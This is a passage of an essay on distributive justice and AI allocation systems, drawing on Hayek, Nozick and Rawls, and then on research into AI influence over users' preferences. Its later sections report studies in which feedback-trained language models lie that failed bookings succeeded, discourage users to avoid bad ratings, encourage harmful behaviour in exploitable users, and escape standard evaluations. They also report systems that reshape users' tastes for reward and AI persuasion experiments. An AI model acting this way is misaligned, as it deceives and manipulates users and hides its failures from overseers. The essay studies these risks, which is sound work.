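Mathematics gives Lange's idea some support. Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet economist, developed linear programming as a way for companies or governments to optimize production. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, notes the irony that economists also generally credit Kantorovich with showing that the most efficient production comes from decentralization. In the workshop, suppose an hour earns $20 for Ben, $15 for Ana and $12 for Chloe, and Ben has enough work for 25 hours a week, Ana for 30 and Chloe for 40. To maximize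 earnings from 60 hours, a planner would give Ben 25, Ana 30 and Chloe the remaining 5. An extra hour would go to Chloe and add $12, which economists call the shadow price of an hour. If the system instead charged $12 an hour, Ben and Ana would take all the hours they could use, and Chloe, who would only break even, would be content with the 5 left over. The hours would be divided as in the plan, and the system could find the right price without asking what anyone earns, by adjusting the charge until requests matched the 60 hours.

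But Chloe gets 5 hours because varnishing pays the least, and nothing about the method makes that fair. The price directs hours to their most valuable use, but dividing them justly is a different problem. Hayek's argument about knowledge is mainly about finding the most valuable use.

Hayek also had an answer to Lange. The example assumes that the members already know what an hour is worth to them, and that the only task is to collect or imitate that knowledge. Hayek came to think of the market as a way to discover things nobody knew beforehand. Ana may not know what she would pay for a Friday evening until someone offers her one. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, more computing power wouldn't help, because the missing information doesn't exist until people decide what to pay. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* set out to compare kinds of planning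 by experiment, but it acknowledges that it doesn't yet give them a common discovery problem, so its results can't settle whether Hayek was right.

The argument also does not show that markets should be left alone. The same paper describes how the economists Bowles, Kirman and Sethi treat Hayek's market as an algorithm that works well or badly depending on the institutions around it, the amount of competition and the kind of knowledge people need to pass on.

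### Whether AI could supply the knowledge

*The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) observes that the collapse of communism discredited central planning for more than a generation. AI has reopened the question. Socialists have argued since the 1930s that better computing would make planning more feasible, according to *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (Conversable Economist, 2023). In 2023 the economist Daron Acemoglu suggested that AI could solve the planner's problem, as reported in *Can Artificial Intelligence Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem?*, a post from the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank. The post compares the idea to an Isaac Asimov story in which machines plan the world economy.

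Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, describe how this might happen. AI could record local knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads, and it could let whoever holds the data interpret and act on far more of it. Both changes would reduce the advantage of leaving a decision to the person on the spot. With a camera above Chloe's bench, for instance, the system might learn to recognize a dry coat of varnish as well as she can, and there would be less reason to ask her when she needs the room.

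Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that no advance in computation can replace competitive discovery in a market. Karadimas (2023) adds that people's preferences don't always match planners' standard measures, such as the quality-adjusted life year (a year of life weighted by how healthy it is). Karadimas concludes that, even with cutting-edge AI, only the people involved have access to much of this local knowledge. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* argues that optimists about AI planning fail to distinguish different kinds of knowledge and treat unsolved problems as engineering details.

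Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, reply that economists in Hayek's tradition draw too much from their philosophical picture of the market. Dapprich and Greenwood think technology has important implications for whether planning is feasible, and it could have none if the problem with planning were a matter of principle that no machine could ever affect.

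Brynjolfsson and Hitzig seem right that AI can capture much of the knowledge that Hayek thought was out of a planner's reach. It's less clear that AI can do without offers and refusals. A record of Ana's past choices won't show what she would pay for a kind of slot that has never existed. A model could guess, and might often guess well, but the obvious way to check the guess is to make her the offer. So an AI planner would probably have to run something like a market, or at least many small experiments, to keep its guesses up to date. McAllester asks a similar question about an economy where humans do none of the work of production, in factories or in management. Even there, efficiency may require competing agents that make local decisions.

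How much this matters for fairness depends on the target. If the cooperative wants the highest possible total welfare, it needs the sort of information that Hayek thought nobody could collect. If it wants nobody to have fewer than 10 hours, it only has to count hours. *The 'Mirage' of Social Justice* (Lister, 2011) points out that Hayek himself accepted a similar floor, since he saw no threat to freedom in a minimum income that the government paid outside the market. He objected to officials setting what each kind of work should pay. The argument from knowledge therefore counts heavily against the welfare scores in the table of timetables, but hardly at all against a floor in hours or money.

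A few people have applied Hayek's argument to AI alignment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Hayek and the planning debate to support the view that optimizing the combined preferences of humanity is computationally intractable. *What do we want AI to align to?* (2025), a personal blog post, goes further and argues that a fixed, unified alignment target is bound to fail as central planning did. It gives the example of a language model aligned with the values of a few hundred years ago, which would seem bizarre to us now. It also warns that a powerful institution could use such a target to replace society's spontaneous order with its own values.

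The example of the old-fashioned model is a strong objection to a target that nobody can revise, but a weaker one to a target that people review every year. Both works also deal with combining everything people value into one objective, which is much more ambitious than dividing 60 hours. Someone could be just as pessimistic about doing that and still think that a system for allocating housing or medical appointments should give people fair shares.

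### Results that nobody planned

Hayek also thought the results of a market were neither just nor unjust, since "there can be no distributive justice where no one distributes." This claim doesn't depend on how hard the calculation is. He compared "social justice" to the phrase "a moral stone". Econlib's *Deontic Facts, Agents, and Hayek* explains that, in his view, nobody has enough knowledge and power to bring about or prevent particular end results in a society, so there is nobody whose conduct "unjust" could describe.

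The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a child born with a cleft palate. The condition is bad and repairing it is good, but nobody has done the child an injustice. Rawls agreed that such natural facts are neither just nor unjust, but added that how institutions deal with them can be either. The encyclopedia says Hayek would have called this a non sequitur. But he would have to agree, it says, that if I wreck your car by accident, my response can be just or unjust even though nobody distributed the damage. It seems to matter that an accountable person caused the damage.

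Lister also finds a gap in Hayek's reasoning. Hayek first accepts that we can call a situation unjust if someone is responsible for bringing it about or allowing it to come about. A few pages later he narrows this to situations created by human will, and says that if nobody intended or foresaw that one person would have much and another little, the result can't be unjust. But a person who had a duty to prevent poverty, and didn't, allowed it to come about. Legislators can also choose among different laws of property and contract, some of which leave the poorest better off than others, and Hayek gives no reason why that choice can't be just or unjust.

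This part of Hayek's position fits AI rather badly. He said that distributive justice is meaningless within a spontaneous order, which arises as people pursue their own purposes under general rules. He allowed that it has meaning within an organization, where someone gives orders for a purpose. An AI system that posts a timetable is clearly a case of organization, because it distributes the hours on its operator's instructions. The swapping scheme looks more like a market, but one developer wrote its rules and can change them overnight.

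Hayek's two arguments are also in some tension when AI is involved. Suppose the system becomes able to forecast that, under the present rules, Chloe will have lost most of her mornings by the spring. Its operator can no longer say that nobody foresaw it, so by Hayek's own wording the result could be unjust. Knowing roughly which members will lose out is enough to make someone answerable for the rules, even if it falls far short of knowing the best use of every hour.

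### Wilt Chamberlain and the upset pattern

Nozick's objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) would apply even if a planner knew everything. He thought that a table of who has what leaves out how they came to have it, which is essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives an example with three possible distributions of income.

| Distribution | A | B | C | Total |
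|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 |
| D2 | 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 |
| D3 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 |

Someone who wants the highest total will choose D2. An egalitarian will choose D1, as will a follower of Rawls's difference principle, because its lowest income is 9. Now suppose that B has enslaved A in D2 and employs C as an overseer, that B and C exploit A in much the same way for one week a month in D1, and that A is entirely free only in D3. Most people would want to know this before choosing. The same goes for the cooperative's timetables X, Y and Z, where a member may have a low score because she gave hours away or because someone took them.

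Nozick calls a principle "end-state" if it uses only the numbers in such a table. Patterned principles, such as sharing by effort, can take some history into account. He thought both kinds failed for another reason, which he explained with his most famous example. It starts with whatever distribution you think is just, say an equal one in which everyone has $10,000. A million people then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who collects $250,000. Each spectator has $9,999.75 left and has seen a game they wanted to see. Chamberlain has $260,000, 26 times as much as anyone else.

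A person who still insists on equality has to call this unjust and move the money again, and then do the same after the next game. Nozick asked how the result could be unjust when the starting shares were just, everyone paid willingly, and nobody who stayed at home had any claim on the spectators' money beforehand. If the spectators were entitled to their money, they were presumably entitled to spend 25 cents of it on basketball. He concluded that no pattern of distribution can last without "continuous interference with people's lives". The philosopher Hillel Steiner joked that patterned theories "create rights to interfere with the rights that they have created".

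On the encyclopedia's reading, Nozick is pointing out a problem inside the egalitarian's own view, because egalitarians first give people shares in the name of justice and then object when people use them. Readers often take him to be assuming instead that liberty matters more than equality, in which case an egalitarian could just disagree. He also isn't accusing anyone of wanting to ban ticket sales.

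### Taxes and the right to transfer

Rawls replied that his principles apply to the basic structure of society and affect each person's holdings only through its rules. The rules include taxes, which people know about before they buy or sell anything. If the tax on Chamberlain's earnings is 70%, he owes $175,000 and keeps $75,000, and he could have worked this out before the season began. In Rawls's words, there are no "unannounced and unpredictable interferences". The tax office doesn't have to stop any trade or know why people made it.

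The political philosopher Will Kymlicka raised a similar problem about ambition. Two equally talented gardeners, Ian and Christine, start with equal land. Ian works long days because he wants a big television, while Christine works less because she likes walking in the woods, so Ian ends up richer. If the difference principle applied directly to them, the state might have to give her some of his money, which seems unfair when they simply wanted different things. Lister gives the same answer as before, that the principle compares social positions, such as that of someone born into a poor family without talents that are currently in demand. It does not apply to the gap between two particular gardeners, provided that the rules they live under are just. This makes Rawls's theory much better suited to people with different preferences than a rule requiring equal incomes.

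Cheyney Ryan and G. A. Cohen attacked a different part of the example in 1977. Nozick assumes that a just share comes with a full right to transfer it, so that whoever receives the money owns all of it. An egalitarian can deny having handed out shares on those terms. Lister explains that if justice requires a progressive income tax, then nobody's just share ever included the right to pass money to Chamberlain tax-free. By taxing him, the state isn't taking back something it gave him outright.

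A levy in the workshop shows how this can roughly preserve a pattern. Suppose members can sell their weekly hours permanently, and Ana buys four from Ben every month. With no levy, Ben would lose all 20 of his hours in five months. Now suppose that at the end of each month, half of anything a member holds above 20 hours goes to whoever holds less than 20. In the first month Ana rises to 24 hours, and the levy brings her back to 22. In the second she rises to 26 and returns to 23. If she keeps buying, her holding eventually moves between 24 just after the levy and 28 just before it, while Ben's moves between 16 and 12. With a levy at rate t, Ana's excess over 20 hours just after paying settles at 4(1 − t)/t. At a rate of a quarter this is 12 hours, so after each levy she would hold 32 and Ben would hold 8.

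The cooperative therefore doesn't have to inspect any sales, and it can choose how closely to hold to equality by setting the rate. But Ana will pay less for hours she expects to lose, and the calculation assumes she keeps buying anyway. A rate of 100% keeps the pattern perfectly but leaves her no reason to buy from Ben. Ben also gets back hours she paid him for, which is the sort of thing Nozick objected to.

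The philosopher Eric Mack has a good reply to Rawls on Nozick's behalf. People's preferences, needs and opportunities change unpredictably, so a state that wants the poorest to do as well as possible over their lifetimes has to keep changing the tax rules. It therefore still interferes with people's lives, because these changes will upset plans they made under the old rules. Rawls himself admitted that even a well-ordered society always needs such adjustments.

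Mack's point seems right for a principle that requires the state to maximize something. It's less of a problem for a rule that is meant to produce a rough result and changes on a known schedule. An AI system could make the problem worse. A human tax office can only change its rates slowly, but software could recalculate the levy every night and keep the hours almost exactly on target. The members would then find it very hard to plan a week's work. A designer who accepts Rawls's reply therefore has a reason to make the system adjust less often than it could.

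Nozick also had an argument that doesn't depend on surprise. He thought taking the results of someone's labour was equivalent to taking hours from them, which made a redistributive state a part-owner of its citizens. Announcing the tax in advance wouldn't answer this objection, because the state would still own part of them. The argument has the most force against taxes on earnings from work, and much less against a levy on hours in a building that a donor left to the cooperative, since none of the members made the building.

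### What Nozick's own theory requires

In place of patterns, Nozick proposed that a person is entitled to something if they acquired it justly when nobody owned it, received it by a just transfer from someone entitled to it, or got it as compensation for an earlier injustice. He called the principle behind each a complicated truth and didn't try to state any of them.

Cohen tried to exploit the gap with a story about a rolling pin. It rolls downhill from one person's kitchen into a neighbour's, and the neighbour innocently mistakes it for one he had lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, so Cohen thought Nozick would have to say that the neighbour now owns it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misreading, because Nozick requires more of a transfer than the absence of injustice, presumably that it be an informed and voluntary exchange. But it agrees that the story shows how little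 Nozick says about what more is required. The same question can arise in trading software. If a synchronization error moves an hour from Ben's account to Ana's and neither notices, nobody can tell from the transaction log who is entitled to it until someone has written a rule for such cases.

Nozick adds a condition taken from John Locke. People have a complaint if others' acquisitions leave them worse off on balance than some baseline, which is probably how well they would have done if nobody had claimed any natural resources. They are then owed compensation, not the return of the resources. He thinks market economies easily meet this condition. Applying it requires comparing people's welfare with what it would have been in a world that never existed. Gabriel's version of the difference principle has a similar difficulty, since it requires comparing a system with designs that nobody has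 built.

Past injustice is the hardest problem for Nozick's theory. According to the encyclopedia, the history of almost all existing holdings includes murder, plunder, enslavement or fraud. Nozick accepted that people might have to settle for taxing groups who are probably better off because of past wrongs and making rough payments to groups who are probably worse off. He even allowed that an end-state principle might guide these payments, though he doubted that the difference principle was the right one. So a theory meant to avoid patterns may need something very like one before it can be applied. An AI system that enforces only voluntary exchange has to accept somebody's list of who owns what at the start, and the Chamberlain argument doesn't show that the list is fair.

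### No common scale of desert or need

Even a planner with perfect knowledge and a levy that everyone could accept would need to know what to aim at. Hayek thought people in a large modern society had too many different aims, both personal and religious or philosophical, to agree on this. He was impressed that markets let people help each other without agreeing. Ben can repair bicycles for a political group whose views he dislikes, and Ana can build a bookcase for books she would never read. Hayek said that before barter, people with different aims who wanted the same means were bound to be enemies.

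Hayek was particularly worried about rewarding merit, by which he meant the quality of a person's effort rather than the value of what they produce. A market can't reward merit reliably, because prices reflect what is scarce and wanted now. A craftsman may work hard for a year, using the best information he has, and find that tastes have changed by the time he finishes. Rawls made much the same point, remarking that nobody thinks a singer becomes less deserving when the demand for singers falls. Paying people by merit would require what the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, quoted by Lister, calls "the ultimate busybody state", because officials would have to judge how well everyone had used their freedom.

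AI would make a busybody state cheaper to run. The workshop's system could measure how long each member spends at the bench, how often they stop for tea and how much material they waste. But these measurements wouldn't show whether Ana deserves more for an hour of careful joinery than Ben does for an hour of hurried repairs. The members disagree about what counts, and more measurements won't give them a common scale.

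The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Hayek overstated the gap between market rewards and merit. Customers reward good work, which usually takes effort and attention, so market rewards tend to follow merit loosely. On this view, the problem is putting one official in charge of judging merit, because that official would probably end up rewarding flattery. The correction is fair, and it suggests that many people's separate judgments are safer than one system's score. But relying on those judgments leaves the members who serve few customers with very little.

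Lister's main reply is that Hayek's target was narrower than his language suggests. Distribution by merit is only one conception of social justice. Neither fair equality of opportunity nor raising the lowest social position requires anyone to rank people by desert. Hayek said that his differences with Rawls were "more verbal than substantial", and he accepted that a minimum income might be a moral duty. Some of his sympathizers object to that concession. One of them, Adam Tebble, calls it a "fatal ambivalence", because a guaranteed minimum changes the distribution and Hayek had said that no distribution could be just. Lister thinks the concession makes sense if Hayek meant to reject only rewards for individual merit.

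This reading may be slightly too simple. In one place Hayek describes what he rejects as the assignment of shares by needs *or* merits, and in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) he objects to imposing any deliberately chosen pattern, including equality. He argued there that the state may coerce people only through equal laws, and so may not treat some people differently to make incomes more equal. But he added that when the state can achieve another legitimate aim in several ways, it may well prefer the one that also reduces inequality, and he gave inheritance law as an example. Lister considers this concession fatal, since the state has to enforce some version of property law anyway and could choose a more equal one.

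Hayek had his own version of the veil of ignorance. The best society, he wrote, is the one in which we would prefer to place our children if we knew that their position would be decided by lot. He concluded that rules should give a person picked at random the best possible chances. This principle resembles Rawls's, but the two can select different rules. Suppose one set of rules gives three social groups of equal size an 80%, 70% and 15% chance of achieving what they want in life, and another gives them 60%, 50% and 40%. A person picked at random has a 55% chance under the first and a 50% chance under the second, so Hayek's principle selects the first. Rawls's selects the second, because the worst-off group has a 40% chance instead of 15%.

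Lister sides with Rawls. Someone born into the group with a 15% chance never agreed to the gamble, and it's hard to tell them that the arrangement is to everyone's advantage when it mainly improves the chances of people who already had better ones. Hayek conceded that it might seem reasonable to write laws that help those with the smallest chances most, but said that general rules could rarely do this. As Lister points out, income support and public money for schools do.

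So a weaker form of the claim that people can't agree on a distribution still holds. Hayek and Rawls agreed that justice is about rules, that merit shouldn't decide people's shares and that nobody should design a society with their own place in it in mind, but they would have chosen different rules. LaCroix considers whether people who disagree about values could agree on a process instead, and doubts that any process can be fully legitimate. Hayek and Rawls could both have accepted a minimum that no one falls below. In the workshop this might be 10 hours each, which doesn't require anyone to compare Ana's aims with Ben's and leaves the other 30 hours open to trade. But a member couldn't be free to sell her last 10 hours and keep the money, at least not permanently, so a little of the interference that Nozick objected to would have to remain.

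## AI systems that change what their users want

With a floor of 10 hours each, the cooperative's members could still trade the other 30. The usual argument for letting them trade is that each member knows best what they want, but that argument is weaker if the system proposing the trades also affects what the members want.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget about that and help her order fast food. The assistant can respect the earlier Alice or the present one, but not both. In a second version, the developer trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. During training, the assistant learned that soothing her worries about her health worked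 better than encouraging her to eat well, so it supports her unhealthy habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied, although the earlier Alice might have been horrified.

Alignment research mostly ignores this problem. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and instead use preferences as a stand-in. They add that current methods for fine-tuning language models treat preferences as fixed.

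### A model of preferences that move

Researchers often describe a system that makes a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. This consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a single reward function that scores every step and never changes. The system looks for a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

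Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, written R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state. This includes their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge what the system does. At each step, the world is in state s, the person is in cognitive state θ, and the system takes an action a. The rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′. An action can therefore change the world, the person or both.

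The same step can now get one score from R_θ and a different score from R_θ′, and the model doesn't specify which one counts. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. They argue that treating θ as part of the state, with a single reward function that depends on it, doesn't avoid the problem. Doing so either means scoring each moment by the person's taste at that moment, which is only one of the possible choices, or leaves the choice open.

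In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first, so he scores the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores every later one +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total is back to zero after two steps and positive from the third. Such a system will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, even though he originally wanted to see no conspiracy theories.

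Most of us would say the converted Bob's opinion shouldn't count. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems desirable. If the system had played Bob difficult music that he hated at first and later loved, we might call the influence education.

### Serving a taste or changing it

Suppose Ana uses a video site that can show her either woodworking tutorials or short clips of workshop accidents. The site plans two months ahead, and its revenue is proportional to how much she enjoys the videos as she watches them. A first month of clips would give her a new taste that she would keep, while a first month of tutorials would leave her with her old one. Her monthly enjoyment is as follows.

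| | Tutorials | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| Old taste | 6 | 2 |
| New taste | 1 | 12 |

Showing Ana tutorials in both months earns the site 6 + 6 = 12. Showing her clips in both months earns 2 + 12 = 14, because she has acquired the new taste by the second month. Switching from tutorials to clips earns 8, and switching from clips to tutorials earns 3. The site earns the most by changing her taste, even though it earns less in the first month than it would by showing tutorials.

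Ana would give different but honest valuations before and after watching the clips. By her initial preference, the tutorials are worth 12 and the clips are worth 2 + 2 = 4, so the site has treated her badly. By her later preference, the clips are worth 12 + 12 = 24 and the tutorials would have been worth only 1 + 1 = 2.

The fact that 24 is the biggest number doesn't settle the matter, because comparing the numbers assumes that a point of enjoyment means the same to Ana before and after the change. The site's own total of 14 relies on the same assumption, since it adds 2 points from one taste to 12 from another. The cooperative needed the same kind of assumption to add Chloe's scores to Ana's.

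### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system. To apply all eight to Ana, we also need to know what would happen without the site. Suppose she would keep her old taste and find slightly worse tutorials by herself, worth 5 a month judged by her old taste and 1 judged by the new one.

| Objective | How it scores a plan | What it selects for Ana |
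|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By her taste at each moment | Clips, 14 to 12 |
| Final reward | By the taste she ends up with | Clips, 24 to 12 |
| Initial reward | By the taste she starts with | Tutorials, 12 to 4 |
| Natural shifts reward | By the tastes she would have had without the system | Tutorials, 12 to 4 |
| Constrained real-time reward | By her taste at each moment, allowing only plans that leave her tastes as they would have been | Tutorials, since it rules out clips |
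| Myopic reward | By her present taste, one month at a time | Tutorials, 6 to 2 |
| Privileged reward | By one taste that the designer considers correct | Whichever the designer's choice favours |
| ParetoUD | By every taste she could come to have, and it must do at least as well as no system on each | Tutorials, or at most a one-in-four chance of clips |

Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time come closest to real-time reward. The usual form of RLHF is more like final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Final reward gives the system even more freedom to manipulate. Converting Bob increases the system's reward even if it acts only once, because Bob judges that first step after he has been converted.

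Using the initial preference to stop a system from changing what its user wants can lock that preference in. Developers do something similar when they learn a reward function once and then train a system on it for a long time. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer measures his preferences, the system will keep him that way, and will pull him back if he starts to lose interest. Measuring again later may not help, because by then he will ask for more conspiracy content.

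Maximizing a person's original preferences does not always remove an AI system's incentive to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. A system that maximizes his original ambition will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores each step at −10. The system will keep him writing anyway, because that is what he originally wanted.

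The natural shifts objective lets a person's tastes develop, but only as they would have without the system, so anything better the person might learn from the system doesn't count. It can also push Derek into poetry. The constrained objective rules out influence altogether, and in most of the examples the only policy it selects is to do nothing. A tutoring system under this rule couldn't give a pupil a new interest in mathematics. A privileged preference might be the one Alice would have if fully informed and thinking calmly, but someone has to decide which preference that is, and a system that pursues it can still lead the person away from it, as with Derek.

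Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". It requires a policy to do at least as well as having no system, according to every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it must also be Pareto efficient, which means that no other passing policy is better by one reward function and at least as good by the rest. This is like requiring a Pareto improvement among Ana's possible selves instead of among three members. For Bob, the only policy that passes is doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that this will happen in many domains, and suggest that it may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system.

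The standard can also be less protective than it sounds, because it applies to expected totals. By Ana's old taste, the site's tutorials give her 12 points, 2 more than she would get without the site. Suppose the site adopts a plan with a one-in-four chance of converting her, which would leave her with only 4 points by her old taste. Her expected total by that taste would be ¾ × 12 + ¼ × 4 = 10, the same as with no site, while her expected total by the new taste would rise from 2 to 7.5. The plan meets the standard, although Ana, with her old taste, might strongly object to the gamble.

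### How far ahead the system plans

If the video site planned only one month at a time, it would show Ana tutorials, because 6 is more than 2. This suggests that developers could prevent unwanted influence by making systems short-sighted. Carroll and colleagues partly support this idea with a proof about simple cases with two reward functions, where a certain action by the system changes the person permanently. If the long-run average real-time reward is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause the change.

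But short-sightedness can cause harm too. Users enjoy clickbait at first but then lose trust in the recommendations, so a system that looks only one step ahead keeps choosing it. Looking further ahead avoids this, which according to Carroll and colleagues was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning. A system that cannot plan ahead is also less useful, and would make a poor tutor or therapist.

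In these deliberately simple examples, the designer knows every reward function, how each one changes, and what would have happened without the system. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since even complete knowledge doesn't settle which preference should count. That seems right, but the examples can't show how often real training produces a system that acts on these incentives.

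### Manipulation learned from user ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence that training can do this. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models and then trained on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The four settings were therapy-like conversations, advice on risky decisions, political questions, and help with bookings.

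In the booking setting, the model used a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see, and the user tended to give a bad rating if the model admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead discouraged the user from taking the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who would reward it for doing so.

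Most real users wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging harmful behaviour, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a group in which only 2% of users would. The model learned to identify these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the descriptions didn't mention that these users were gullible.

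The countermeasures worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety examples made little difference, even when they were up to 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with a second model before training helped more in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change after training, so a developer relying on them could have released the model.

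The experiment used only simulated users, who were designed to be exploitable. The model is also small and dated by current standards, although Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. The results show that a model can learn these strategies through ordinary training, but not how many people the strategies would work on. Some of the strategies also don't change users' preferences. Someone who believes a lie about a flight still wants the flight, so a system can sometimes get a good rating by changing only what its user believes.

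### Persuasion of real people

Later experiments measured AI's influence on real people, although researchers instructed the models to persuade rather than training them on approval. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

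The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They voted on which issues to use, had about eight hours of paid preparation each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more. The AI systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI system that had beaten them, they still lost by 4.1 points.

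Most of the advantage seems to come from speed and volume. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI systems write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of its claims were false.

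The fourth experiment used real money. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence relative to the control group, and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

The effects on opinion mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on a new decision about donating. So one conversation is a weak way to change what people want in the long run, and we don't know whether repeated conversations would do more. The participants were also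 paid volunteers with little at stake. But a system that needs Ana to agree to a swap only has to persuade her until she accepts.

### Constructive alignment

If AI systems are bound to influence people, one option is to set rules for how they may do it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes this, starting from three claims about preferences. First, preferences have layers, from passing wants and practical goals to a person's identity and most general values. Alice's request for fast food, for example, conflicts with her goal of being healthier. Second, preferences change over time. Third, people form preferences partly through interaction, including interactions meant to measure them. For example, people tend to favor a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the probabilities are identical. So a system can't avoid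 influencing Ana just by asking her what she wants.

Their model resembles Carroll and colleagues', but it separates the person's beliefs from their preferences, and the system's actions from the way its designers present options. The system tries to maximize an estimate of the person's true well-being over a whole period, subject to five constraints:

- *Inner coherence.* The system must not cause too much conflict between the layers of a person's preferences.
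- *Reflective endorsement.* At the end of the period, the person must not be too dissatisfied with how it went.
- *Bounded influence.* The person's preferences must stay close to where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.
- *Epistemic integrity.* Factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences must not be expected to grow.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less certain the system is about what a person wants, the more it should protect their future options.

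This mixes outcome-based and procedural criteria. The target is still well-being, which nobody can observe directly, but the constraints govern how a person comes to want things. Kanwal and Tran judge reflective endorsement by the preferences a person has at the end, so it has the same weakness as final reward. After his conversion, Bob would endorse it, and Ana would endorse the clips by 24 points to 2.

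Bounded influence is the main safeguard against this. Let Δ(t) be the distance in period t between a person's expected preferences with the system and under the baseline. Δ(t) must never exceed a limit δ, and its sum over all periods must not exceed a budget B. Suppose we put Ana's taste on a scale from 0 for tutorials to 1 for clips, and the site moves her to 0.1 when she would otherwise have stayed at 0. If she remains there for a year, counting in months, this uses 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 of the budget, even though her taste hasn't changed since the first month. The formula therefore penalizes lasting changes more than brief ones, even when the changes are good.

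Developers would also have to check this constraint for each user, because a system that completely converted 2% of its users and did not affect the rest would move the average taste by only 0.02.

How much an AI system appears to have changed someone's preferences depends on the baseline. A pupil who comes to love mathematics is far from where she would have been with no teaching, but perhaps not far from where a good human tutor would have taken her. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the comparison in education. They also accept that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when, for example, someone's existing preferences come from addiction. Choosing the baseline therefore means deciding which influences are acceptable, much the same decision that Carroll and colleagues' objectives left to the designer.

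Epistemic integrity seems the most useful of the five, because people can often check facts without agreeing about values. It would rule out the lie about the booking, but it might not rule out the question about the weather in New York or 37 true claims that all support the same side. Kanwal and Tran haven't tested the proposal or specified its limits or methods of measurement. Other researchers would align a system with the norms of its role, such as a tutor's, rather than with its user's preferences.

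### Acceptance that the system produced

A designer who judges by outcomes can update the target whenever Ben's preferences change. But this isn't safe if the system can also move those preferences towards whatever is easiest to provide, because it could then get a high score by changing what Ben wants instead of changing the timetable.

A procedural criterion avoids having to choose a target, but it relies on people's acceptance as evidence that a trade is good for them. Suppose half of the swaps the system could propose to Ana are suitable, meaning that she would judge them right for her after a week to think without pressure. If she accepts 90% of the suitable swaps and 20% of the others, the chance that a swap she accepts is suitable is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. If the system becomes so persuasive that she also accepts 80% of the unsuitable ones, that chance falls to 0.45/(0.45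 + 0.40), or about 53%, barely above the 50% she would get by picking swaps at random. Yet the share of offers she accepts rises from 55% to 85%, so anyone who judges the system by its acceptance rate will think it has improved.

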